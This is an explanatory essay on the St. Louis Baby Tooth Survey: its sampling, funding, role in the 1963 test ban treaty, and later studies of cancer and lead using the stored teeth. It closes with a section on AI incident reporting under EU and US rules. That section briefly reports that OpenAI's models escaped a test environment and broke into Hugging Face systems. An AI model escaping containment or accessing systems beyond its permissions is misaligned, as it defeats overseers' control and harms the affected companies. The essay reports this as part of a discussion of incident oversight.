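The survey included only children whose parents volunteered by filling in a form and sending off a tooth, so families who trusted scientists or already worried about fallout were probably overrepresented. Supporters of the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the largest American group against nuclear testing, were mostly white, well educated and middle class, according to the dissertation *Anti-nuclear liberals and the bomb*. Tooth donors in St. Louis may have been similar, but SANE's membership is only weak evidence of that. The survey did not group its teeth by income or race, so its averages cannot show whether exposure among the city's children differed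 by either.

This is less of a problem than it would be in an opinion poll. Bottle-fed babies in the city mostly drank milk from the same dairies, regardless of their parents' views on nuclear weapons. The exposure was also over before anyone asked for the teeth, so a mother who read about strontium-90 in 1960 and switched to another kind of milk could not change the amount in a crown that had finished forming in 1953.

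Rosenthal's main series also covers only children who were bottle-fed from birth, so its averages do not necessarily apply to breast-fed children.

No amount of publicity could have brought in teeth from children who died before losing any, such as a child who died of leukaemia at four. These early deaths were too rare to change the average level of strontium-90 much, but they would matter a great deal to anyone using the teeth to study illness.

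### How independent was it?

The federal government paid for much of the survey. The National Institute of Dental Research, part of the US Public Health Service, gave the dental school $197,454 to set up its laboratory and run the measurements. The Danforth Foundation and the Leukemia Guild of Missouri and Illinois also contributed money. Rosenthal later had federal grants from the National Center for Radiological Health and the Environmental Protection Agency.

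The committee also received $10,000 from the J.M. Kaplan Fund in 1960. STL Reporter's *Operation Tooth* emphasizes that a congressman exposed the fund in 1964 as a channel for CIA money, but it offers no evidence that the CIA was involved in this grant and concedes that the connection is uncertain.

So the survey was independent of the Atomic Energy Commission, which tested the bombs, but not of the government. The commission did not choose the teeth, and the survey did not need the commission's records or permission. A commercial laboratory and later the university measured the samples, and anyone could compare the results with the Public Health Service's figures for milk. This arrangement protected the findings, but the survey still depended on federal and foundation grants, and collection and testing stopped when those ended in 1970. By then about 100,000 of the teeth had never been used,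 according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

The commission had reasons to welcome the measurements. Its laboratory had wanted more data on children's teeth in 1958, and in 1969 the commission published a paper by Rosenthal on the St. Louis teeth in its symposium series. Its open disagreements with the committee were about how fallout affected people's safety, which measuring teeth could not settle.

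The committee's own aims are less clear. Officially it existed to inform, and the physicist Michael Friedlander, a long-standing member, recalled in *From Alamogordo to the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* that its purpose was to collect information and distribute it as widely as possible. Later writers have described it more politically. History News Network calls it a group opposed to nuclear war and above-ground tests, and Alvarez and Mangano believe the survey deliberately combined research with a movement to end the arms race. Neither man is a neutral observer, since Mangano directs the organisation that now owns the unused teeth and both have long campaigned on nuclear issues.

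Earlier evidence also supports the political reading. In 1957 Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, another of the committee's leaders, helped Pauling draft a petition for an end to nuclear testing, which more than 9,000 scientists signed. A newspaper headline from August 1962, preserved on the website *CNI & the Baby Tooth Survey*, reads "CNI urges abandonment of nuclear race". Many of the leaders probably wanted the tests to stop and expected accurate information to help.

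That should make readers careful with the committee's statements about policy and risk. It is a weaker reason to doubt the measurements, because Rosenthal's results matched milk figures the committee did not control, and Rytomaa found a similar rise in Finland.

### Eric Reiss's testimony

Most accounts of the survey's influence on the treaty mention Eric Reiss, Louise Reiss's husband and a professor of medicine at Washington University. Mangano writes that the tooth study entered politics when Eric Reiss presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty. The committee's written testimony from August 1963 gives a different impression.

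Blumenthal, Commoner and six colleagues (1963), including Reiss, prepared the statement for hearings on fallout held by a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses of Congress. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations held separate hearings on the treaty from 12 to 27 August (*Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963).

The statement was about iodine-131 near the Nevada test site, and its summary and conclusions do not mention baby teeth. The Atomic Energy Commission had maintained that the tests posed no discernible threat to people living nearby. It had mostly measured radiation from the ground and air and compared it with limits for external exposure. Blumenthal and colleagues pointed out that this ignored exposure through milk. They calculated that even if radiation in a pasture was just within the external limit, a child who drank milk from a cow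 grazing there could receive 175 to 1,200 rad to the thyroid.

They then applied the same reasoning to 189 of the commission's own published readings, taken after 31 tests. Their higher estimate put the possible thyroid dose at 100 rad or more in 50 places, and their lower estimate did so in 15 of them. At 100 rad, they expected about one child in 285 to develop thyroid cancer. They argued that most of this exposure had been avoidable, because officials could have told families to drink powdered milk or milk from another region temporarily.

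This outside analysis was impressive, and it did not require collecting teeth. But it was an odd argument for the treaty, because Blumenthal and colleagues warned that at least seven underground tests had leaked radioactive material, and the treaty allowed underground tests to continue. The committee published a version in its journal as *Local Fallout*, whose recommendations were for better monitoring, public warnings and medical follow-up of the exposed children.

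Congress may still have heard about the teeth from the committee. The statement mentions earlier testimony on worldwide fallout, and Reiss may have discussed the survey when answering questions. But the August 1963 testimony came too late to bring about the treaty. American, British and Soviet negotiators had initialled the text in Moscow on 25 July. Three days before the date on the committee's statement, the Democrat and Chronicle's *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (1963) reported that the treaty was heading for "overwhelming ratification".

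### What else led to the treaty

The three governments began negotiating in 1958, a few weeks before the survey started. The main obstacle was how to detect secret underground tests. The Soviet Union would not accept the inspections the United States wanted, and Realtime1960s' *Agreement reached on nuclear test ban* explains that the final treaty left out underground tests for this reason. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a strong reason to reach some agreement.

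Security also dominated the discussion in Washington. A March 1963 Senate hearing on the negotiations, published as *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, opened with a demand that any agreement not put the nation's security at risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had misgivings about the finished treaty but supported it, according to the State Department's *August 1963*. In the Senate debate, part of which is in the CIA's archive as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), one speaker reassured colleagues that nearly all the witnesses believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons.

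Fallout was nevertheless part of the case for the treaty. In a televised speech the day after the text was initialled, President Kennedy spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (CounterPunch, 2022), an article about the survey, quotes these words, but they do not mention teeth. The best-known story about Kennedy and fallout doesn't mention teeth either. In that story, which Alvarez and Mangano repeat from a biography by Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy learns that rain brings fallout to the ground, looks out of the window, and asks whether it is in the rain outside.

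Kennedy was already seeking a ban on atmospheric tests more than two months before Reiss published the first tooth results. In September 1961, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that the three powers stop all tests that produced fallout, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused.

The public had been worried even longer. SANE had about 130 chapters by the summer of 1958, before the survey had collected any teeth, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. The historian Paul Boyer's article *From Activism to Apathy* cites a two-part feature in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1959 titled "Fallout: The Silent Killer". This concern makes it difficult to isolate the effect of one study in St. Louis.

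The most direct link between the survey and the president is a telephone call. Louise Reiss's son remembered answering the phone at home and hearing John Kennedy ask to speak to his mother. Alvarez and Mangano add that the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, received the survey's results and discussed them with Kennedy. If both accounts are right, Kennedy knew about the survey and took an interest in it, but it is still unclear whether it changed his policy, as he had favoured a test ban since at least 1961.

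Ritter is more careful than most writers about the survey's influence on the treaty. In his entry, he credits St. Louis activists with an important role in pressuring the government, but writes only that the 1963 announcement about the teeth "preceded" the treaty. He also suggests that grassroots activism and the survey probably contributed to President Eisenhower's decision to suspend testing in 1959. This is less convincing, because the suspension began at the end of October 1958, before the survey started. The survey could at most have helped to prolong it.

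Decades later, Commoner gave a different explanation of how the survey mattered. He said that parents had flooded the Senate with letters, and that senators were impressed because these parents "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain why it was dangerous. This is plausible, because the survey had put forms about strontium-90 into homes all over St. Louis and magazines such as *Newsweek* had covered it nationally, so parents could learn about strontium-90 long before the survey had any results. But Commoner was describing the success of his own campaign, and the vote was not close. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963, 14 more than the two-thirds majority it needed.

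## Linking what was in the teeth to illness

The St. Louis survey measured what children had absorbed, but nobody tracked their health afterward. The teeth in the published results could not have been used to study illness, because the laboratory had pooled them. Such a study needed whole teeth that could still be matched to the children's names.

In 2001, a biology professor at Washington University looking for storage space found about 85,000 of the survey's teeth in an old ammunition bunker. Later accounts give a number closer to 100,000. The university gave the collection to Joseph Mangano's non-profit organisation, the Radiation and Public Health Project.

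### The dispute over power stations

The project had already published a study of baby teeth in 2000, which the authorities received poorly. In *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth as a Factor in Early Childhood Cancer*, Gould, Sternglass, Mangano and three colleagues reported on 515 children, most of them born after the last atmospheric bomb test in 1980. They found about three times as much strontium-90 as they expected to remain from the tests, and blamed nuclear power stations and Brookhaven National Laboratory, a research centre on Long Island, for the excess. They also argued that cancer among children under five in Suffolk County, New York, rose and fell with the strontium in local teeth.

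Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses American nuclear power stations, replied point by point in *Issues Raised by Gould, et al*. Bomb tests had released 16.8 million curies of strontium-90 and the Chernobyl accident about 216,000. All the nuclear power stations in the United States together typically released a thousandth of a curie a year, and at that rate would take 216 million years to match Chernobyl.

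The figure for power stations comes from the companies that run them, which monitor their own discharges and report them every year, so a sceptic might reasonably distrust it. Outsiders can test soil and milk themselves, as Consumers Union tested milk in 1958, and strontium from a power station would have to reach both before it reached children's teeth. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Radiation Protection and the “Tooth Fairy” Issue* of December 2004 lists the lack of such sampling among the project's failings.

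Gould and colleagues also had a problem with their baseline, which was the amount of strontium-90 children would have had if none had entered the atmosphere after 1970. But France and China carried out 41 more atmospheric tests between 1970 and 1980. The commission's staff pointed out that these tests had kept the amount in the atmosphere roughly constant for years, which is consistent with Rosenthal's milk figures. If the baseline is too low, ordinary bomb fallout will look like strontium from a new source.

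The natural test of the theory was to compare children near power stations with children far from them. But the project had very few teeth from the areas of New York and New Jersey it considered low-exposure, and it left those out of the analysis.

The link with cancer depended on the delay assumed between birth and disease. Gould and colleagues reported that strontium levels at birth matched cancer rates best with a delay of three years. The commission's staff saw no medical reason to choose three years for all childhood cancers. The cancer figures covered only 1987 to 1993, and two short series that rise and fall will often match if a researcher can choose the delay between them.

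Some of the staff's other objections were weaker. Gould and colleagues had corrected each tooth for radioactive decay since the child's birth. The staff replied that dentine, the tissue under the enamel, keeps taking up strontium until the tooth falls out, so the correction could overstate the level at birth by 30% to 40%. This conflicts with the St. Louis and Helsinki work, which treated a finished crown as nearly stable. The size of the error is also doubtful, because strontium-90 has a half-life of 28.7 years. A correction that large would require 11 to 14 years of decay, and many baby teeth fall out well before then. Even a 40% overstatement would leave the teeth with about twice the expected level.

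The staff also cited a government survey of cancer deaths around 62 nuclear facilities. In counties with a nuclear power station, the risk of death from childhood leukaemia relative to neighbouring counties was 1.08 before the station opened and 1.03 afterwards. This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't exclude a small one, as the staff acknowledged, because many people in a county live far from its power station.

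The commission concluded in its 2004 backgrounder that the project's studies had "little or no credibility". It was defending an industry it regulated, so its verdict deserves some caution, but the objections about quantities and the baseline do not depend on trusting the commission. The project was independent of the nuclear industry, but it still chose a poor baseline and dropped the comparison it most needed.

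### Twelve deaths

The stored teeth from St. Louis allowed a better design, because Mangano's group could find donors who had developed cancer and measure the strontium-90 in their own teeth. The group carried out a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who have a disease and compare their past exposure with that of similar people without it. The method suits rare diseases because the laboratory needs to test only the patients and a few healthy people for each patient.

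According to Medical Xpress' *Study of baby teeth yields new findings on nuclear fallout* (2009), the group identified 6,340 suitable teeth, found addresses for 2,703 donors and sent out surveys. The surveys identified 77 men with cancer, who had given 97 teeth. One was Edward Ketterer, an orthodontist who died of cancer at 47. The group compared these teeth with 194 from healthy donors. The published paper, *Elevated in vivo strontium-90 from nuclear weapons test fallout among cancer decedents* (2011), mentions the 85,000 stored teeth at the start of its abstract, but the comparison used only 291.

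Strontium-90 levels in donors who had survived cancer did not differ significantly from those in healthy donors, but levels in donors who had died of cancer were 122% higher than in the healthy group. The abstract gives this result as an odds ratio of 2.22, which could easily mislead because an odds ratio normally compares how common something is in two groups. This number seems to be just the average strontium level of the donors who died divided by that of the healthy donors, so it does not mean that children with more strontium were twice as likely to die.

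The abstract does not give the number of men who had died, but an online encyclopedia entry on the survey gives it as 12. In a group that small, a few unusual readings can greatly change the average. If ten of the men had ordinary levels and two had about eight times as much, the average would more than double.

Single teeth are also difficult to measure, since even Rytomaa's pooled samples had given only a weak signal. By 2009, about 70% of the strontium-90 in teeth from around 1960 had decayed, though better counters would have made up for some of this. Random errors usually make a difference between two groups harder to detect, but with 12 people they can also create a false one.

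The difference is surprisingly large. It is about the same size as the gap Rosenthal found between children in California and children near the Gulf of Mexico, yet these donors grew up in and around one city and were born within three years of one another. A gap like this is possible, but it would need an explanation, such as a different milk supply, and nobody has offered one.

It is also unclear why only the men who died had more strontium. Fatal cancers may have different causes from curable ones. But dividing patients into two groups and comparing each with healthy people gives two chances of a false positive. At the significance level in the abstract (p < 0.04), at least one would occur by chance alone about 8% of the time.

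The result also fits badly with a 2002 federal estimate, cited by Mangano, of 15,000 cancer deaths from fallout nationwide. That is about one death for every 12,000 people living in the United States in 1960. Even if children were four times as vulnerable as the average person, about one of the 2,703 donors would eventually die from fallout. Around 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so roughly a thousand of the donors will get it anyway. Either the federal estimate is far too low or most of the 12 deaths were not caused by fallout.

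Mangano told the press that the toll was probably far greater than earlier estimates, and the paper's abstract refers to "many thousands" of deaths. HuffPost's *Did the Atom Bomb Test Fallout Cause Cancer?* describes the study as the first evidence of harm to Americans based on actual levels of fallout in their bodies, but adds that nobody could yet estimate the number of victims. By March 2011 Mangano was more careful and wrote that the findings were "not yet conclusive". That is a fair description, because 12 deaths are too few to overturn the federal estimate, though that estimate is only a calculation and may be wrong.

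Stephen Musolino complained that the study confused correlation with causation. He was a radiation specialist at Brookhaven, the laboratory that the project had blamed in 2000. He arguably conceded too much, since it is not clear that there was a correlation. The encyclopedia entry also says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found the study seriously flawed, but the commission's backgrounder came out more than six years before the paper. The backgrounder's complaint about small samples does apply to the 2011 study, but another of its main complaints, that the project did not use control groups, does not, because the 2011 study had matched controls.

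A later paper, *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023), does not seem to settle the matter. It compared recent cancer mortality in several high-fallout areas with mortality in the states that had received the least fallout. Mortality was higher in the high-fallout areas, and the difference was greatest among people born in the early 1960s, when fallout peaked.

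If fallout were responsible, we would expect that pattern by year of birth. But the study compared places, which also differ in smoking, income and medical care, and the people who died in a high-fallout area had not necessarily grown up there. Despite the paper's title, the abstract contains no estimate of deaths. It describes the analysis as preliminary and proposes measuring the teeth of people who died of cancer alongside those of controls, the same design used in 2011. With enough deaths, that design could give a much clearer answer.

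### Finding the donors again

Researchers at Harvard have since started a much larger follow-up, the St. Louis Baby Tooth–Later Life Health Study. The cards that came with the teeth gave each child's name, address and birthday, and the team used an address-checking service to search public records for the same people about sixty years later. Between June 2021 and September 2024, it recruited 5,361 of the roughly 55,000 donors.

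Participants fill in health surveys and take cognitive tests online. There is no paper version, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Study*, but participants can have someone help them with the online one. The team hopes to repeat the surveys every two or three years. It is also requesting blood and toenail samples from about 1,000 randomly chosen participants, and tap water from some of them.

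The study has some ties to the Radiation and Public Health Project, which owns the teeth, and Mangano co-wrote the study's best-known paper so far. But the National Institutes of Health pays for the study, and researchers at Harvard lead it.

### Cancer near Coldwater Creek

That paper is about a different source of radiation. During and after the Second World War, the Mallinckrodt Chemical Works refined uranium for atomic bombs in downtown St. Louis. Its radioactive waste went to a site north of the city, where some of it lay uncovered on the ground and leached into Coldwater Creek. The government officially acknowledged the contamination only in the late 1980s.

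Two earlier investigations had found little cause for alarm. Missouri's health department examined cancers from 1996 to 2011 among people then living near the creek and concluded that the pattern did not look like the result of radiation. But many of those people had moved there as adults, after the clean-up began. A federal agency calculated a low risk for earlier residents, but it estimated their possible intake of radioactive material mostly from measurements made decades after the waste had entered the creek.

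The cards in the tooth collection recorded the addresses of thousands of children from the years when radioactive waste was at the Coldwater Creek site. In *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, Leung, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the distance from each address to the creek and asked the donors whether they had ever had cancer. The study had usable data for 4,209 people, with an average age of 63.

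The researchers did not measure radioactivity in any teeth. They estimated exposure from how far people had lived from the creek, using addresses recorded because of the tooth collection. News reports that baby teeth had revealed the cancer risk were therefore wrong about the method. Measuring strontium-90 in the teeth would not have helped, because this waste came from refining uranium, not from fission.

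| Childhood distance from the creek | Donors reporting cancer | Odds ratio, any cancer (95% interval) | Odds ratio, radiosensitive cancers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km or less | 39 of 130 (30.0%) | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) | 1.85 (1.21 to 2.81) |
| Over 1 to 5 km | 164 of 583 (28.1%) | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.59) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Over 5 to 20 km | 495 of 1,956 (25.3%) | above 1, not significant | above 1, not significant |
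| Over 20 km | 311 of 1,303 (23.9%) | comparison group | comparison group |

The odds of cancer are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds were 39 to 91 (0.43) within a kilometre of the creek and 311 to 992 (0.31) beyond 20 km, a ratio of about 1.37. The ratio was 1.44 after Leung and colleagues adjusted for sex, race, decade of birth, the father's education, and family and neighbourhood income. The 95% confidence interval, 0.96 to 2.14, just includes 1, which would mean no difference in odds.

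Leung and colleagues estimate that living within a kilometre of the creek raised the risk of cancer by 29%, or about 700 extra cases per 10,000 people. That is about nine extra cancers among the 130 people in the nearest group. The summary by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health presents the study's odds ratio of 1.44 as a 44% higher risk, but an odds ratio is close to a risk ratio only when a disease is rare, and about a quarter of these donors had had cancer.

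The risk of cancer declined steadily with distance from the creek, which makes the evidence stronger than nine cancers alone might suggest. The trend was statistically significant for all cancers together. It was clearest for those the researchers classed as radiosensitive, meaning that radiation in childhood is known to cause them: leukaemia and cancers of the breast, thyroid and basal cells of the skin. For the remaining cancers it was weaker and not significant. More smoking or poverty near the creek would not obviously explain why the trend was clearest for radiosensitive cancers.

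But that argument depends on which cancers count as radiosensitive. When Leung and colleagues used a list based on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings, the radiosensitive cancers no longer stood out. They argued that the commission's list came from people exposed to a single large dose, such as atomic bomb survivors, whereas children near the creek received small doses over years, some of it from inside the body. They may be right, but the choice of list is still open to dispute.

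Doctors also find more thyroid, prostate and skin cancers when they screen more for them, and people who grew up beside a polluted creek may get more check-ups. Without those three cancers, the association was weaker, and only 11 cases remained in the group that grew up nearest the creek.

The odds ratio for any cancer within a kilometre was 2.33 among men and 1.02 among women. Leung and colleagues suggest that boys may have played in the creek more, but the difference could also be due to chance, because there were so few cancers in the nearest group.

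### Who answered the survey

The donors reported their own cancers. Few people forget whether they have had cancer, so the figures for cancer of any type taken together should be fairly reliable, but people may misremember the type. This matters particularly for skin cancer, because the study counted basal cell cancer as radiosensitive and squamous cell cancer as not, and a patient who had a growth removed twenty years ago may not know which it was.

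Donors who died of cancer before 2021 could not answer the survey, so if the creek had killed some of the children who lived beside it, the survey would understate the danger. The earlier case-control study included men who had died, and its result came entirely from them.

Self-selection could instead have made the result too high. The creek has been in the news for years, and a former resident with cancer has a reason to join a study about it. Leung and colleagues found that people who had lived within 20 km of the creek were less likely to take part than others. This is reassuring but doesn't settle the question. Sick people from near the creek could still have joined more readily than healthy people from the same streets, even if few people from there joined overall, and about nine extra patients would be enough to produce the difference.

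Parents wrote their addresses on the tooth cards before anyone thought of the creek as a danger, so the study avoids a common problem in which illness affects how people remember where they lived.

The study also gives some idea of who the tooth donors were, which the original survey did not report. About 95% of the participants were non-Hispanic white, and about 60% had fathers with some education beyond high school. These figures support the suspicion that the Baby Tooth Survey mostly reached white, well-educated families, although donors who answer a health survey in their sixties are not a random sample of all donors. Leung and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to the whole St. Louis area.

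Shortly before the paper appeared, Congress extended the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act to people in the St. Louis area, though the question of cause was still unsettled. The act provides payments and health screening.

### Lead in the same teeth

Researchers have had more success linking later health to lead in teeth than to strontium-90. Lead harms the brain, and the effects show up in cognitive test scores. A few hundred people can be enough for such a study because everyone who takes the test contributes a result. A study of a rare cancer needs many more people because most of them never develop it.

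Herbert Needleman's 1979 study measured the lead in children's baby teeth and tested the intelligence of the same children. When researchers measure exposure and effect in the same child, they do not have to compare whole cities, and if they test the children promptly, they do not have to find them decades later. Confounding is still a danger. Children in poorer homes may take in more lead and also go to worse schools, so researchers have to compare children from similar families.

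Other researchers measured lead in blood and followed the children as they grew. A Boston study that enrolled newborns found that lead levels at age two were still associated with cognitive function at age ten. *Low-level environmental lead exposure in childhood and adult intellectual function*, which followed the same group into adulthood, says that this and similar studies contributed to the federal decision in 1991 to set a new action level of 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Health officials thus had a threshold based partly on measured effects in children, which they had lacked for strontium-90 in the 1950s.

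The Harvard team has now measured lead in the St. Louis teeth. A tooth grows in layers, and a laser can sample them one at a time, so the laboratory can estimate how much lead a child took in at different stages before and after birth.

*Prenatal and Early Postnatal Lead Exposure* reported the team's first major result from these measurements in October 2025. It covered lead exposure from about the second trimester of pregnancy to six months after birth. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people with more lead in their teeth from before birth had a higher risk of major depression and more anxiety symptoms later in life.

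In February 2026 the team reported results from tests of memory and thinking. According to the American Academy of Neurology, the study included 715 people with an average age of 62, whose baby teeth contained a median of 1.34 parts per million of lead. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prenatal lead exposure associated with worse cognitive function in adulthood* reports that women exposed to more lead early in life did worse on the tests. The news aggregator Particle News puts the difference at 0.16 standard deviations for each extra part per million in the second trimester, about the same as three years of ageing. It adds that the link was not significant in men, or for lead from later in pregnancy or after birth.

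This design is much stronger than one based on distance from a creek, because the team measured the exposure in each person's own tooth and tested the outcome directly. But HealthDay's *Prenatal lead exposure linked to adulthood cognitive function* (2026) reports that people with more lead did better on the vocabulary test, which is hard to explain as an effect of lead. A study that looks at several tests, stages of development and both sexes will also produce some associations by chance. Still, the finding in women is more believable because it agrees with a large body of research on lead in children.

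Newer studies do not have to wait sixty years for results. Mount Sinai (2026) describes one that compared metals in children's baby teeth with brain scans and behaviour recorded more than a decade after exposure. Its researchers tried to identify the weeks of pregnancy and infancy when the brain was most vulnerable.

### Why the leftover teeth were worth keeping

Later researchers could use the tooth survey's collection to study lead, depression and uranium waste, although its organisers had not set out to study any of them. This was possible because the collection contained individual teeth, facts about each child's early life, and enough information to find the child again. Where one of these was missing, the teeth were much less useful. The laboratory had destroyed many of the teeth it measured, and the Harvard team has no access to the original results, so it cannot tell donors what the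 survey found in the 1960s.

Alvarez and Mangano credit the "wisdom and extraordinary effort" of those who preserved the collection. Luck also played a large part, because the laboratory might have ground up the remaining teeth if the grants had continued after 1970.

Keeping names with samples also raises a problem of consent. Parents in the 1960s agreed to a study of fallout, and their children were too young to consent. The Harvard team tells the donors it has tracked down that its invitation "might be a bit of a strange letter to receive". It asks for their consent before surveying them and says it has no current plan to extract DNA from the teeth.

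## What is counted now: incident reports and company figures

Nobody collects evidence of AI harms the way the Baby Tooth Survey collected teeth. The public learns about these harms mainly from news stories, which volunteers and software sort into incident databases, and from figures that AI companies choose to publish. Some laws also require companies to report serious incidents to regulators, but the public rarely sees those reports.

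The Public Health Service tested milk from the same areas every month, whether or not anyone there had complained. Neither incident reports nor company figures provide this kind of sentinel measurement. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a harm and reporting it. Company figures can cover harms that nobody reports, but the company decides what to measure and whether to measure it again.

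### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest reporting duties. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. They must do so as soon as they have established a causal link between their system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*).

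Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A programmer's gradual loss of skill fits none of these categories. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot would not count either, unless it seriously harmed the teenager's health. A slight bias in hiring software might breach fundamental rights, but somebody would have to notice it, and rejected applicants seldom know how the software ranked everyone else.

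The need for a causal link is an obstacle to reporting even grave harms. In the earlier example, fallout causes ten extra cases of leukaemia in a city that would have had a hundred anyway. Each of the 110 cases has about a 9% chance of being due to fallout, which few people would call a reasonable likelihood. Under a rule like Article 73, a bomb-testing agency might never have had to report any of these cases.

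Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and reviewing information about how their products perform in use, whether or not an incident has occurred, so it looks more promising for slow harms. However, its purpose is to tell providers when a product needs fixing, and they do not have to publish what they find. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 72 specifies no method of analysis, so two companies could both comply but produce results that could not be compared.

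The Article 73 reporting duty formally applies from August 2026, as the European Commission expected in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Articles 72 and 73 apply to almost no systems.

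The Omnibus also replaced a compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will stay outside the act unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore spend many years using a hiring tool launched in 2026 without its provider having to report an incident.

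Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The AI Office could enforce the duty only from August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

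Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident, so it also misses gradual changes in skill and dependence. It applies to the company that provides the model. A small firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model would generally have no duty under it, although that firm may know much more about the app's users than the provider does.

### Gaps in the reporting of sudden incidents

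Regulators do not seem to hear about all sudden incidents either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU rules covered this incident but may not cover future ones. OpenAI notified the European authorities. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

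A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The office already knew about it, and the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. The Commission would not have needed to ask if it had complete reports. Specialists could inspect the computer systems involved in these incidents afterwards, but a gradual change in millions of users leaves no comparable evidence to inspect.

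California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are narrower than the European rules. Both apply to only a few developers of the most advanced models and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Neither law requires companies to make their incident reports public.

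The words "single incident" exclude diffuse harm almost by definition. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand separate suicides, none of the deaths would reach the threshold on its own. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents as of May 2026, so most of the world's AI systems were not covered by such a requirement.

### Databases built from the news

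Outsiders have tried to fill the gap with public databases. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it. Most of its contributors send in articles they have come across, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. Just 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Like the volunteers in St. Louis, they have built a useful collection without waiting for a company or regulator, but they can only submit incidents that somebody has already written about.

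The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It uses language models to classify groups of articles from a news service. The software processes news in four-day windows, so it may treat a court filing and a follow-up story a month later as separate incidents. It also picks up articles that discuss a problem in general without describing a particular event.

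Six things must happen before a harm appears in either database. Somebody must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it relevant. If half the harms that reached each step got through it, about one in 64 would end up in the database. In reality the odds vary greatly. A shocking reply from an American chatbot may go viral within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news.

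The databases are therefore least informative about slow and widely spread harms. They are valuable for learning how AI can hurt people, and the details of one well-described case may alert doctors or engineers to a danger nobody had considered. A yearly total is a different matter, because it mixes several things together:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

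Suppose that in one year chatbot use triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and press attention doubles the share of harms that reach a database. Recorded incidents would triple (3 × ½ × 2), even though each use had become safer.

Readers can easily mistake incident reports for evidence of how common a harm is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The post was informal, and the incidents behind it could not show how common the fraud was.

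### The missing denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of denominators the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Self-driving cars are the exception, because companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision and the miles driven, so anyone can calculate collisions per million miles. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare the news-based record with a much more complete one. In the AI Incident Database, they found 75 incidents involving self-driving cars over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days.

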